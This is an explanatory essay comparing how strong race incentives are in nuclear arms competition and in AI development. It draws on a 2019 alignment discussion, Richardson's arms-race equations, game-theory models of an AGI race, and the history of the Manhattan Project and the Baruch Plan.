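# Race Incentives in Nuclear Arms Competition and AI Development: Why Their Strength May Differ

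## What is being compared, and where the disagreement began

A nuclear arms competition is a contest between states to acquire nuclear weapons, to build larger and better arsenals, or to strike before the other side can. The best-known one was between the United States and the Soviet Union in the four decades after 1945. In AI development, companies compete to release the most capable systems, the United States and China compete to lead the field, and armed forces look for military uses. People who worry about where this leads often treat the nuclear case as a precedent. They argue that states raced to build the bomb despite its dangers, so somebody will race to build dangerous AI. How well the precedent applies depends on how much each kind of competitor has to gain from hurrying, and people disagree about that.

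### An exchange in 2019

In August 2019, participants in an online discussion of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) disagreed about whether nuclear weapons are a good model for AI risk. One suggested that coordination is easier for nuclear weapons than for AI. The commenter who had started the conversation disagreed, granting that outsiders can more easily track who is making nuclear weapons but saying that the incentives to "beat the other team" did not seem nearly as strong in AI. Another participant asked whether that really meant the incentives were stronger for nuclear weapons, then leaned toward the opposite view, because the returns to having more of existing nuclear technology fall off quickly and AI probably has no such early ceiling. This participant, who admitted knowing very little about nuclear weapons, wondered whether they really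 disagreed about whether AI would become a weapon. The opening commenter had set military uses aside from the start, and the conversation moved on.

The opening commenter had four reasons. AI researchers in 2019 mostly published their work, and many disliked the idea of working for the military. Governments cared about narrow applications and avoided artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading laboratories, were not enemies in the way the United States and Germany had been. The danger under discussion was an accident, which nobody wants, so the Chernobyl reactor seemed a better comparison than the atomic bomb.

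Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued along similar lines in an interview on August 6, 2019, which the research group AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Shah said he had recently posted a comment about the nuclear analogy. He saw no discrete point at which a developer could declare the race won, and expected a lead in AI to shift the balance of power gradually. He would worry a little if the United States and China believed that whoever reaches AGI first "wins the universe." Even then, he expected both to take some care, because extinction is worse than losing.

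Some of these reasons have held up better than others. The opening commenter weakly predicted that the conditions of 2019 would last for twenty years or until AGI arrived, whichever came sooner, except for openness, which was already fading. Governments' distance from AGI ended much sooner than that. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes an intense competition for global leadership in AI and cites a proposal for a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. One participant in the 2019 discussion had warned that governments would step in for national security reasons once AGI came close. Shah's points about finish lines and extinction are more durable because neither depends on researchers' attitudes in a particular year.

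### What a race incentive is

Nobody in the exchange fixed what "incentive" was supposed to measure, and quite a lot hangs on it. A *race incentive* is how much an actor gains by speeding up because a rival exists, over what it would do with no rival. Write V for the value that the actor expects from a course of action. Then

$$R = \big[V(\text{fast, rival}) - V(\text{slow, rival})\big] - \big[V(\text{fast, alone}) - V(\text{slow, alone})\big]$$

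Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with no competitors would earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a system one year earlier, because customers would pay for an additional year. Now suppose a competitor has a similar product nearly ready. If the company waited, it would also lose $6 billion worth of customers to that competitor, so releasing early is now worth $16 billion more than waiting. The race incentive is the $6 billion that the competitor adds. The race incentive can also be negative, because a developer that can cheaply copy whatever its competitor publishes may do best to let the competitor release first.

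The race incentive is therefore different from total spending. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product in 1944. That figure measures the size of the effort, but not how much of it the United States would have made anyway. The article's discussion of motives is more relevant to the race incentive. Most of the scientists who pressed for the project, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The definition calls for comparing how hard they worked with how hard they would have worked had they known that no other state had a serious nuclear programme during the war, though nobody can observe the latter.

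Hostility is also a poor predictor of whether rivals will race. Nazi Germany was an extremely hostile rival, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. His armaments minister and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Conversely, companies whose staff are on good terms can still take customers from each other. So the friendly relations between OpenAI and DeepMind in 2019 were weaker evidence against a race than the commenter thought.

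The German case also shows that the incentive to race depends on what a country believes about its rival. In the late 1950s, many American experts thought the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which carry a nuclear weapon from one continent to another in about half an hour. They urged the United States to build its own as fast as possible. A 1961 US intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that better intelligence could have delayed both the bomb and the ICBM, but this is conjecture in support of a policy argument. The missile counts are much firmer evidence, and they are enough to show that a mistaken belief about a rival can create a real incentive to race.

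The danger of a race is separate from the strength of the incentive to race. Two states with thousands of nuclear weapons each can destroy one another and still have little to gain from building one more. Software companies competed hard over web browsers in the 1990s even though no lives were at stake.

### Three nuclear competitions

"The nuclear arms race" covers at least three competitions, which ran at different speeds and for different prizes.

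One was the race to build the first bomb, which ran from the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 to the first test in 1945. It had something close to a finish line, because a country either had a working bomb or did not. The winner would have a monopoly until another country built its own bomb.

The build-up came next, a long contest for more and better weapons after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A *warhead* is the part of a weapon that explodes. Its power, or yield, is usually given in kilotons or megatons. A *megaton* is the energy of a million tons of TNT, or more than sixty Hiroshima bombs. A *delivery system* carries the warhead to its target, and can be a bomber, a land-based missile, or a missile launched from a submarine. States competed over all of these, and over accuracy, but there was no point at which one of them could stop and declare itself the winner. They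 could, however, reach a *second-strike capability*, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. Extra warheads add much less beyond that point, and these are the diminishing returns that the participant in the 2019 discussion had in mind.

The remaining competition is over who fires first in a crisis. Leaders have minutes to act, and speeding up means launching sooner with the weapons a country already has. A leader who expects an attack, and whose missiles are unprotected on the ground, may see an advantage in using them before they are destroyed. A second-strike capability removes much of that advantage. The build-up and the crisis are connected, though, because a weapon built to win one can worsen the other. For example, the hurry to deploy ICBMs hastened a situation in which a US president has only minutes to respond to a warning of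 attack.

A country can therefore be under heavy pressure in one of these competitions and hardly any in another. For a state with a secure second-strike force, the race to the first bomb is over and a further build-up offers little, but a night of false alarms might still be terrifying.

### Four AI competitions

The AI side is messier, because the competitions run at the same time and share their participants.

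Companies compete over products and revenue, mainly with *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given moment. (Some writers on regulation reserve the term for models that could seriously threaten public safety.) Training and running such a model takes a great deal of *computing power*, which means very many specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Some companies release *open weights*, meaning they publish the numbers that training has produced inside a model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Hatz, discussing proposals to control chips the way governments control uranium, notes that the nuclear case has no direct parallel to open weights. A country that stole a warhead design still had to make the plutonium, whereas a competitor can download a finished model.

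States compete too, chiefly the United States and China, and for them the prize is broader: economic strength, influence over other countries, and some prestige. A government can take part without building a model itself, by subsidising its own companies or restricting a rival's access to chips.

Armed forces compete over military uses of AI in weapons, intelligence and planning. This part of the AI competition looks most like a traditional arms race, and the commenter who opened the discussion in 2019 left it out.

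Whether the competition to reach AGI counts as a separate race depends on what the first developer would gain. If it gained a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, the race would have a finish line and an enormous prize. Shah would be surprised if the first human-level AI gave its owner anything close to that. Without such an advantage, the race to AGI blends into the commercial and national competitions already going on.

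One company can take part in all four races with a single model, by selling it to businesses, licensing it to a defence ministry, serving as a national champion and treating it as a step towards AGI. Its incentive to race then combines all four, and an outsider will have trouble telling which one drove a given decision to hurry.

### How the answer depends on the pair

An AI company that stays a few months behind its main competitor loses customers until its next release, which is painful but probably recoverable. The American scientists of 1942 had a far stronger incentive to race, because they believed that coming second meant a Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb. But the same company has a stronger incentive than a Soviet or American military planner had in 1980. The planner's forces could already survive an attack and then destroy the attacker's cities, so another hundred warheads would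 have changed very little, while a better model could make a big difference to the company's year. If the AI developer is instead a government convinced that the first AGI will bring permanent dominance, even the comparison with 1942 is close.

In the 2019 exchange, the opening commenter was comparing the race between the United States and Germany to build the first bomb with AI development at the fairly collegial laboratories of the time. The participant who replied was thinking about the later build-up of existing nuclear technology, and about an AI whose usefulness keeps growing. Both could be right, since they were comparing different things. Another participant came close to saying so, arguing that the nuclear analogy works for the period before several parties have the technology, when the first to get it might gain a decisive advantage, but not afterwards.

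### Why many scholars avoid "arms race"

The academic literature uses the analogy in equally varied ways. Hatz, a researcher in peace and conflict studies at Uppsala University, searched scholarly databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory. The search yielded 43 works, which fall into four groups: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. "Nuclear" refers to something different in almost every group. Examples include Szilard's attempt to persuade fellow physicists to keep fission research secret, the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, deterrence between the superpowers, and the licensing of power stations. The works on international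 security deal most directly with competition.

Hatz found a fair amount of agreement about the term "arms race". Scholars tend to hold that AI competition as a whole is not one, mainly because arms races are about weapons and AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Many prefer "technology race". Some compare AI competition to other precedents, such as competition for patents or the US–Soviet Space Race, in which prestige played a large part. The exception is military AI, where several scholars see the makings of an arms race.

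That agreement settles less than it might appear to, because the review's criteria admitted works that look to the nuclear case for lessons about governing AI, whether or not they estimated anyone's race incentive. These works also rely on the same nuclear history, a limitation that some of them acknowledge, according to Hatz. Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even without a close resemblance, because nuclear theory provides terms for stating precisely where two strategic situations differ.

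AI's general-purpose character, the main reason for dropping the term, could make race incentives either weaker or stronger than they are for nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon is worth very little to a state with no adversaries, so nearly all the effort that goes into one counts as a response to actual or expected rivals. AI would attract heavy investment even with a single developer, and the definition excludes that investment. Racing may therefore account for a smaller share of spending on AI than on nuclear weapons. But a rival's lead in AI could set a country back in trade, intelligence and military strength at the same time, so the total amount spent on racing could still be larger for AI.

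## How a rival's progress becomes a reason to speed up

A company hurries because it loses customers if it falls behind, but two states may race even though each would be content to leave the other alone. The usual explanation is the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), contrasts this with ordinary life, where householders can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except criminals. The navy that Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas a British victory at sea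 would bring Britain no nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that Britain could threaten their colonies and trade in any quarrel. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany had built its fleet against Britain but the British often overlooked the threat that their own fleet posed to Germany.

The dilemma is worst for a state that would suffer badly if it held back while its rival armed. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait for clear evidence. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the atomic bombs of 1945. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first. The two camps could therefore have disagreed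 about whether to hurry even if they had agreed about Soviet intentions.

### When a race settles and when it runs away

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, turned this kind of mutual alarm into a pair of equations. Let *u* and *v* be the armaments of two nations. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = kv - \alpha u + g, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = lu - \beta v + h$$

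The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's stock of weapons. The coefficients α and β represent the burden, in money and fatigue, that each nation bears in keeping up its own weapons. The constants *g* and *h* represent standing grievances and are negative for a nation that is content.

To see whether the race settles, suppose the second nation adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The first nation then adds arms until the extra burden balances the extra alarm, which happens when its stock has risen by *k*/α. The second nation responds to that rise with a further (*k*/α)(*l*/β), and so on. Each full round of responses multiplies the original unit by *kl*/αβ. If that number is below one, the responses shrink and the race settles. So the condition is

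$$kl < \alpha\beta$$

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a lecture from Florida State University, derives the same condition by the standard method. Any departure from the balance point grows or decays at rates λ that solve λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − *kl*) = 0. The two solutions are real numbers with a negative sum and a product of αβ − *kl*. The departure dies away if the product is positive, because both solutions are then negative, and grows if the product is negative, because one solution is then positive.

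Suppose two identical nations each have a burden coefficient of 0.4, a grievance of 10 and a reaction coefficient of 0.3, with time measured in years. These values are invented. Here *kl* (0.09) is less than αβ (0.16), so the race settles. If both nations start with no weapons, each nation's stock grows by 10 − 0.1*u* units a year, where *u* is its current stock. Growth starts at 10 units a year, falls to 5 when each side has 50 units, and stops at 100 units. If neither nation had reacted to the other's weapons, each would have stopped at 25.

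If the reaction coefficient rises to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, *kl* is 0.25, which is more than 0.16, and each stock grows by 10 + 0.1*u* a year. Each nation has about 172 units after ten years, 639 after twenty and 1,909 after thirty.

The runaway case doesn't require a grievance. Suppose these same jumpy nations each have a grievance of −10, meaning that each is content with the other. They disarm if each holds 80 units, but arm without limit if each holds 120. Defensiveness alone drives the buildup in this example, and Richardson suspected that it also explains much of what people blame on aggressive intentions.

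Real nations run out of money, so the thirty-year figure is not a literal forecast. Richardson also applied the equations to the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He assumed that the two opposing alliances had the same coefficients, treated trade between them as a kind of negative armament, and plotted each year-on-year rise in total spending against the average total for the two years. The points lay very close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. This slope estimates *k* − α and puts the race well inside the runaway region.

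There were only four data points, though, and a good fit would not show that the alliances were reacting to each other. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the economist Ron Smith (2020) notes that spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries are responding to a third. Similarly, two AI companies may both be spending more because they are chasing the same growth in demand. Smith concludes that data on military spending provide limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure the spending and what other variables they include.

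I find the model more useful for asking what makes a reaction large or small.

Jervis argues that how much a state must arm in response to a rival depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Where defence is easier, a state can restore its safety by adding fewer arms than its rival did, so each response is smaller than the one before. Most European leaders before 1914 believed that the attacker had the advantage, so Jervis is not surprised that Richardson's theory of arms races fits those years.

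Nuclear weapons are unusual because no country can defend against them, yet a country that is attacked can still destroy the attacker. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, Jervis argues, neither has a purely military reason to respond quickly or strongly to the other's additions. In Richardson's terms, *k* falls. India and Pakistan, a case Smith mentions, fit this loosely. Their military budgets seemed to follow a stable action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, which broke down at about the time both countries went nuclear. This is weak evidence at most, because such estimates are fragile.

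### Whether hurrying pays

Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", whereas game theory assumes that people do stop to think. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a *stag hunt*, each side does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's in which hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

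The same contest can be either game, depending on the stakes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models this with two countries that each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive *A*. The other receives *B*, the value of adopting AGI second. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, or war between great powers.

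A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country at baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Country accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Suppose the rival stays at baseline. Subtracting the top entry in that column from the bottom one gives the gain from accelerating, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. Accelerating therefore pays when

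$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second. If the rival accelerates, the same subtraction gives (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The *c* drops out because the country incurs it whether or not it accelerates too. As long as first place is worth more than second, the country always does better to accelerate when its rival does.

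Two invented cases show the change from one game to the other. In both, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10.

| Outcome for one country | *A* = 100, *B* = 20 | *A* = 70, *B* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone | 66 | 54 |
| Both at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 50 |
| At baseline alone | 34 | 46 |

With the large gap between first and second place, the left side of the condition is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which exceeds 10. Each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, and they end up with 50 each when they could have had 60, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With the small gap, the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and a country that accelerates while the other holds back drops from 60 to 54. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs are ranked as in a stag hunt.

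A large prize does not guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. If hurrying barely improves the odds, so that *x* is 0.45, even the gap of 80 contributes only 4.

In the model, having an incentive to race is also different from deciding to race. A country with no rival would be certain of first place and would lose *c* by hurrying. A rival at baseline adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to the value of hurrying. This amount is 16 in one case and 4 in the other. Both are incentives to race, but only the 16 outweighs the danger. A rival that is already accelerating adds a further 10, because holding back no longer avoids the danger.

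In the stag hunt, a country's best choice depends largely on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. Let *q* be the probability that the rival does so. Holding back gives the country a better average payoff when *qc* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which in the small-gap case means when *q* is above 0.4. A country that thinks the probability is lower than that should accelerate, even though both countries would be better off at baseline. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for countries to check on each other.

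In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the view they want to refute as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that it assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or likely to. They doubt that AGI would bring such dominance and think racing adds more danger than its supporters admit, which would make *A* − *B* smaller and *c* larger. They grant that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but reply that no opponent is certain to and that a country's own racing makes its opponent more likely to race. This last point seems to me their most important objection, and a game in which both sides choose once, at the same time, cannot represent it.

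Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also written for RAND, starts from a game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the highest growth but both sides choose sabotage. Repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the outcome worse, while shared risks could make cooperation possible if they are serious enough. Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game, in which interim returns from partial progress affect the players' choices. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the decision of when to deploy under the risk of a shared catastrophe.

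### Effort when rivals are close

In the RAND model, the countries start level, but economists who study patent races have asked what happens when one competitor pulls ahead. In the main model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows.

An earlier doctoral thesis by Vickers (1985), *Patent Races and Market Structure*, has a version simple enough to solve completely. Two firms compete for a prize worth *V*, which goes to whichever first gets a set number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war. A firm's effort is the rate at which it can expect to complete stages, and the cost of effort rises with its square. When victory requires a lead of many stages, the solution is:

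| Gap in stages | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of completing the next stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.305*V* | 0.305*V* | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.305*V* | 0.152*V* | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0.152*V* | 0.038*V* | 4/5 |
| 3 | 0.038*V* | 0.005*V* | 8/9 |

The next stage changes each firm's prospects a great deal when the two are level. When one is three stages ahead, it will probably win anyway, and the follower would need a run of successes just to catch up, so neither has much reason to spend. Vickers assumes that a prize next year is worth as much as a prize today, so a firm with no rival would have no reason to hurry, and all the effort in the table is a response to the other firm.

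Vickers also solved a more realistic race, in which the first firm to finish a fixed number of stages wins the prize. Effort now also depends on how close the firms are to the end. Two level firms each put in 0.299*V* with three stages left and 0.667*V* with one left. If one firm has one stage left and the other has two, they put in 0.378*V* and 0.250*V*, and the leader wins about 80 percent of the time. The closeness of the rival can matter more than the closeness of the finish. Against a rival with three stages left, a leader puts in 0.308*V* with two stages left but only 0.170*V* with one left.

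These results depend on strong assumptions: the firms are equally capable, each knows exactly where the other stands, neither earns anything until the race ends, the loser gets nothing, and haste endangers nobody. Some of the findings hold in other models. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) also found that both firms intensify their efforts when the follower catches up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that the follower competes vigorously if it can jump ahead, but should drop out if the leader can be sure of staying in front.

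The claim that close contests produce the most effort is plausible but does not always hold, and laboratory tests give it mixed support. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that participants' average effort was highest when they were tied. But Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the Harris and Vickers model directly and found that investment mostly did not vary with the gap between competitors as predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close behind, and wide gaps did not bring the contest close to a monopoly.

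The patent-race model is also somewhat hard to apply to states, because a firm that loses a patent race misses a prize, whereas a state that loses an arms race may fear for its survival. Smith recalls a principle from evolutionary biology that the fox is running for its dinner and the rabbit for its life. The American experts who called for a faster ICBM programme in the late 1950s acted as one would expect if they feared the consequences of coming second and thought they could still catch up. An AI developer that is well behind may keep trying for a more ordinary reason, which is that copying the leader's methods could let it skip some of the work.

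### Politics, mistakes and third parties

All these models treat a country or company as a single calculating actor. Smith cites the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who thought the action-reaction account of arms races highly dubious and attributed them to each country's own armaments policy. Spending that an arms industry would have won anyway is hard to separate from spending on the race, because a lobby usually needs to point to a rival to justify its requests. Domestic politics can also discourage arming. Jervis notes that when a state has pressing needs at home, it must give up more to buy weapons, so it behaves as though it were less vulnerable.

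A larger gap is that Abraham and colleagues assume both countries see the same risks and rewards, when leaders often misread what a rival is reacting to. At a Senate hearing in 1949, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with Senator Tom Connally that only a nation planning aggression had any cause to fear the NATO treaty. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. Jervis argues that leaders who think this way arm too much because they suppose that the only cost of arming is money. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake, as Britain did in the 1930s when it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

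Officials sometimes do not consider mutual restraint at all. A 1903 British army memorandum on a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and it favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, as Jervis points out, although in a stag hunt that possibility is the only good reason to hold back.

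The number of rivals also matters. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them would be stable alone. In the settled example above, two nations with a reaction coefficient of 0.3 and a burden coefficient of 0.4 level off at 100 units each. If an identical third nation joins, each nation reacts to the weapons of two others, so the combined reaction of 0.6 exceeds the burden coefficient and all three arm without limit.

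With more rivals, it is also harder to count on all of them to hold back. In the small-gap case, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will. Suppose it instead has five rivals, any one of which could cause the shared danger by accelerating, and it thinks each has an independent 80 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is about 33 percent, which is below the threshold. If the other payoffs stay the same, the country should accelerate, even though it trusts each rival as much as before.

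## What being first with the atomic bomb was worth

German chemists split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists who had fled fascism soon worried about what Hitler might do with the discovery. They included Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which adds that many people thought Germany could be as much as two years ahead. That guess was reasonable because Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany.

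Fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the United States moved from studying whether a bomb was possible to trying to build one. In June, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's physics laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. The American bombs were not due until a year later. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists knew as much as his own. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American project.

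Germany gave up on a crash programme that same month, just as the Americans began to race in earnest. The German scientists still believed they were far ahead until they heard the news of Hiroshima, as Bernstein and Cassidy recount in *Physics Today*. People on both sides therefore thought Germany was in the lead, which made the Americans hurry but gave the Germans no reason to.

### What the Allies learned, and why they carried on

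According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they were told. British intelligence agreed by the end of the year, because it could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, conceded in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not treat the matter as closed while reports that Germany had enough raw material remained unexplained.

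Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race. In June he spoke of the race to some of them in the past tense. That November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories and papers, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have kept some doubt until the spring of 1945. His doubt was reasonable, because failing to find a bomb project does not prove that none exists and a mistake could have been catastrophic, but the same argument would justify almost any amount of effort against almost any rival.

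Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist to leave once the German threat had gone. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) reproduces a passage in which he explains that he had stayed until then because he could not rule out Germany finding a shortcut. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying, and although he showed that it was largely invented, they made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving with colleagues. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

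In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote four decades later, Rotblat lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat also remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

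These months give some evidence of how hard the United States would work on a bomb with no rival in the race, and it worked just as hard. Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, which the CERN Courier notes was common knowledge at Los Alamos, but a country can want a weapon against an enemy that is not competing to build one. The evidence is imperfect, though, because by 1944 the government had already paid for most of the factories, so finishing was cheap compared with starting, and if Rotblat remembered correctly, Groves already had another rival in mind. Fear of Germany probably mattered a great deal to the decision to build the bomb and much less to the decision to finish it.

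### How many bombs there were

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, but for most of that time it had very few. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official totals. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, an unofficial count by the American environmental group NRDC, gives higher totals throughout but also shows slow growth at first.

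| Year | Bombs built (Department of Energy) | Stockpile (Department of Energy) | Stockpile (NRDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 235 |

Even the lower figures overstate how many bombs were ready to use. In April 1947 the arsenal probably contained parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the armed forces had too few trained teams to assemble the few bombs they had, and they estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about four hundred. Someone present when Truman learned the true state of the stockpile remembered him looking "grim and gray".

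In his memorandum *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves (1945) expected to produce three bombs in August and seven in December, with more to follow. But the United States built only seven in all of 1946. Groves was struggling to hold the project together after the war, and technical problems threatened to close part of the Hanford reactor complex, which made the plutonium.

By 1949 the US arsenal was large enough for a serious plan of attack, which called for strikes on seventy Soviet cities in about thirty days. The official stockpile at the end of 1948 was fifty bombs, fewer than one per city. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, asked six officers what the attack would achieve. The officers were told to assume that every bomb would reach its target, which was generous. On that assumption, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and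 colleagues) estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent.

Harmon and colleagues did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender. They thought it would make most Soviet citizens angrier at the United States and more willing to fight. It would not seriously slow the Soviet army's initial advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, though fuel shortages would weaken that army later. The Second World War, which killed around 27 million Soviet citizens without bringing down their government, makes these conclusions easier to believe. Harmon and colleagues still wanted as many bombs as possible, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

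### What Washington tried to get

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. He went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 planning to leave the threat unspoken. The plan did not work, according to the Department of Energy's history of the period. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, openly asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference broke up with little progress, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a tool of diplomacy.

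Stimson had warned that this approach would only increase Soviet suspicion. He wanted to go to Moscow directly and offer to stop all work on bombs if the Soviet Union did the same. Without such a partnership, he expected a secret and desperate arms race. Truman said he agreed but never committed himself, and his cabinet was unenthusiastic. In polls that month, about 70 percent of the public, and more than 90 percent of the members of Congress who replied, opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries.

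The monopoly did not keep Soviet power out of Eastern Europe either. The Soviet Union set up communist governments across most of the region in these years, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. Anything the bomb may have prevented is harder to see because it did not happen. *NSC 68*, a 1950 strategy review by the National Security Council, judged that the US atomic force was probably enough, for the moment, to deter a deliberate attack. That could well have been right, but nobody has shown that Stalin would have attacked otherwise.

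### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) describes seven proposals for controlling atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946, beginning with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's. The most ambitious American version came from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal in March 1946. Under this plan, an international authority would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself, so a state found running its own uranium plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed.

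Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to a history from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. He presented the plan on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban the bomb, destroy all existing ones within three months of ratification, and keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan needed Soviet cooperation and was never carried out.

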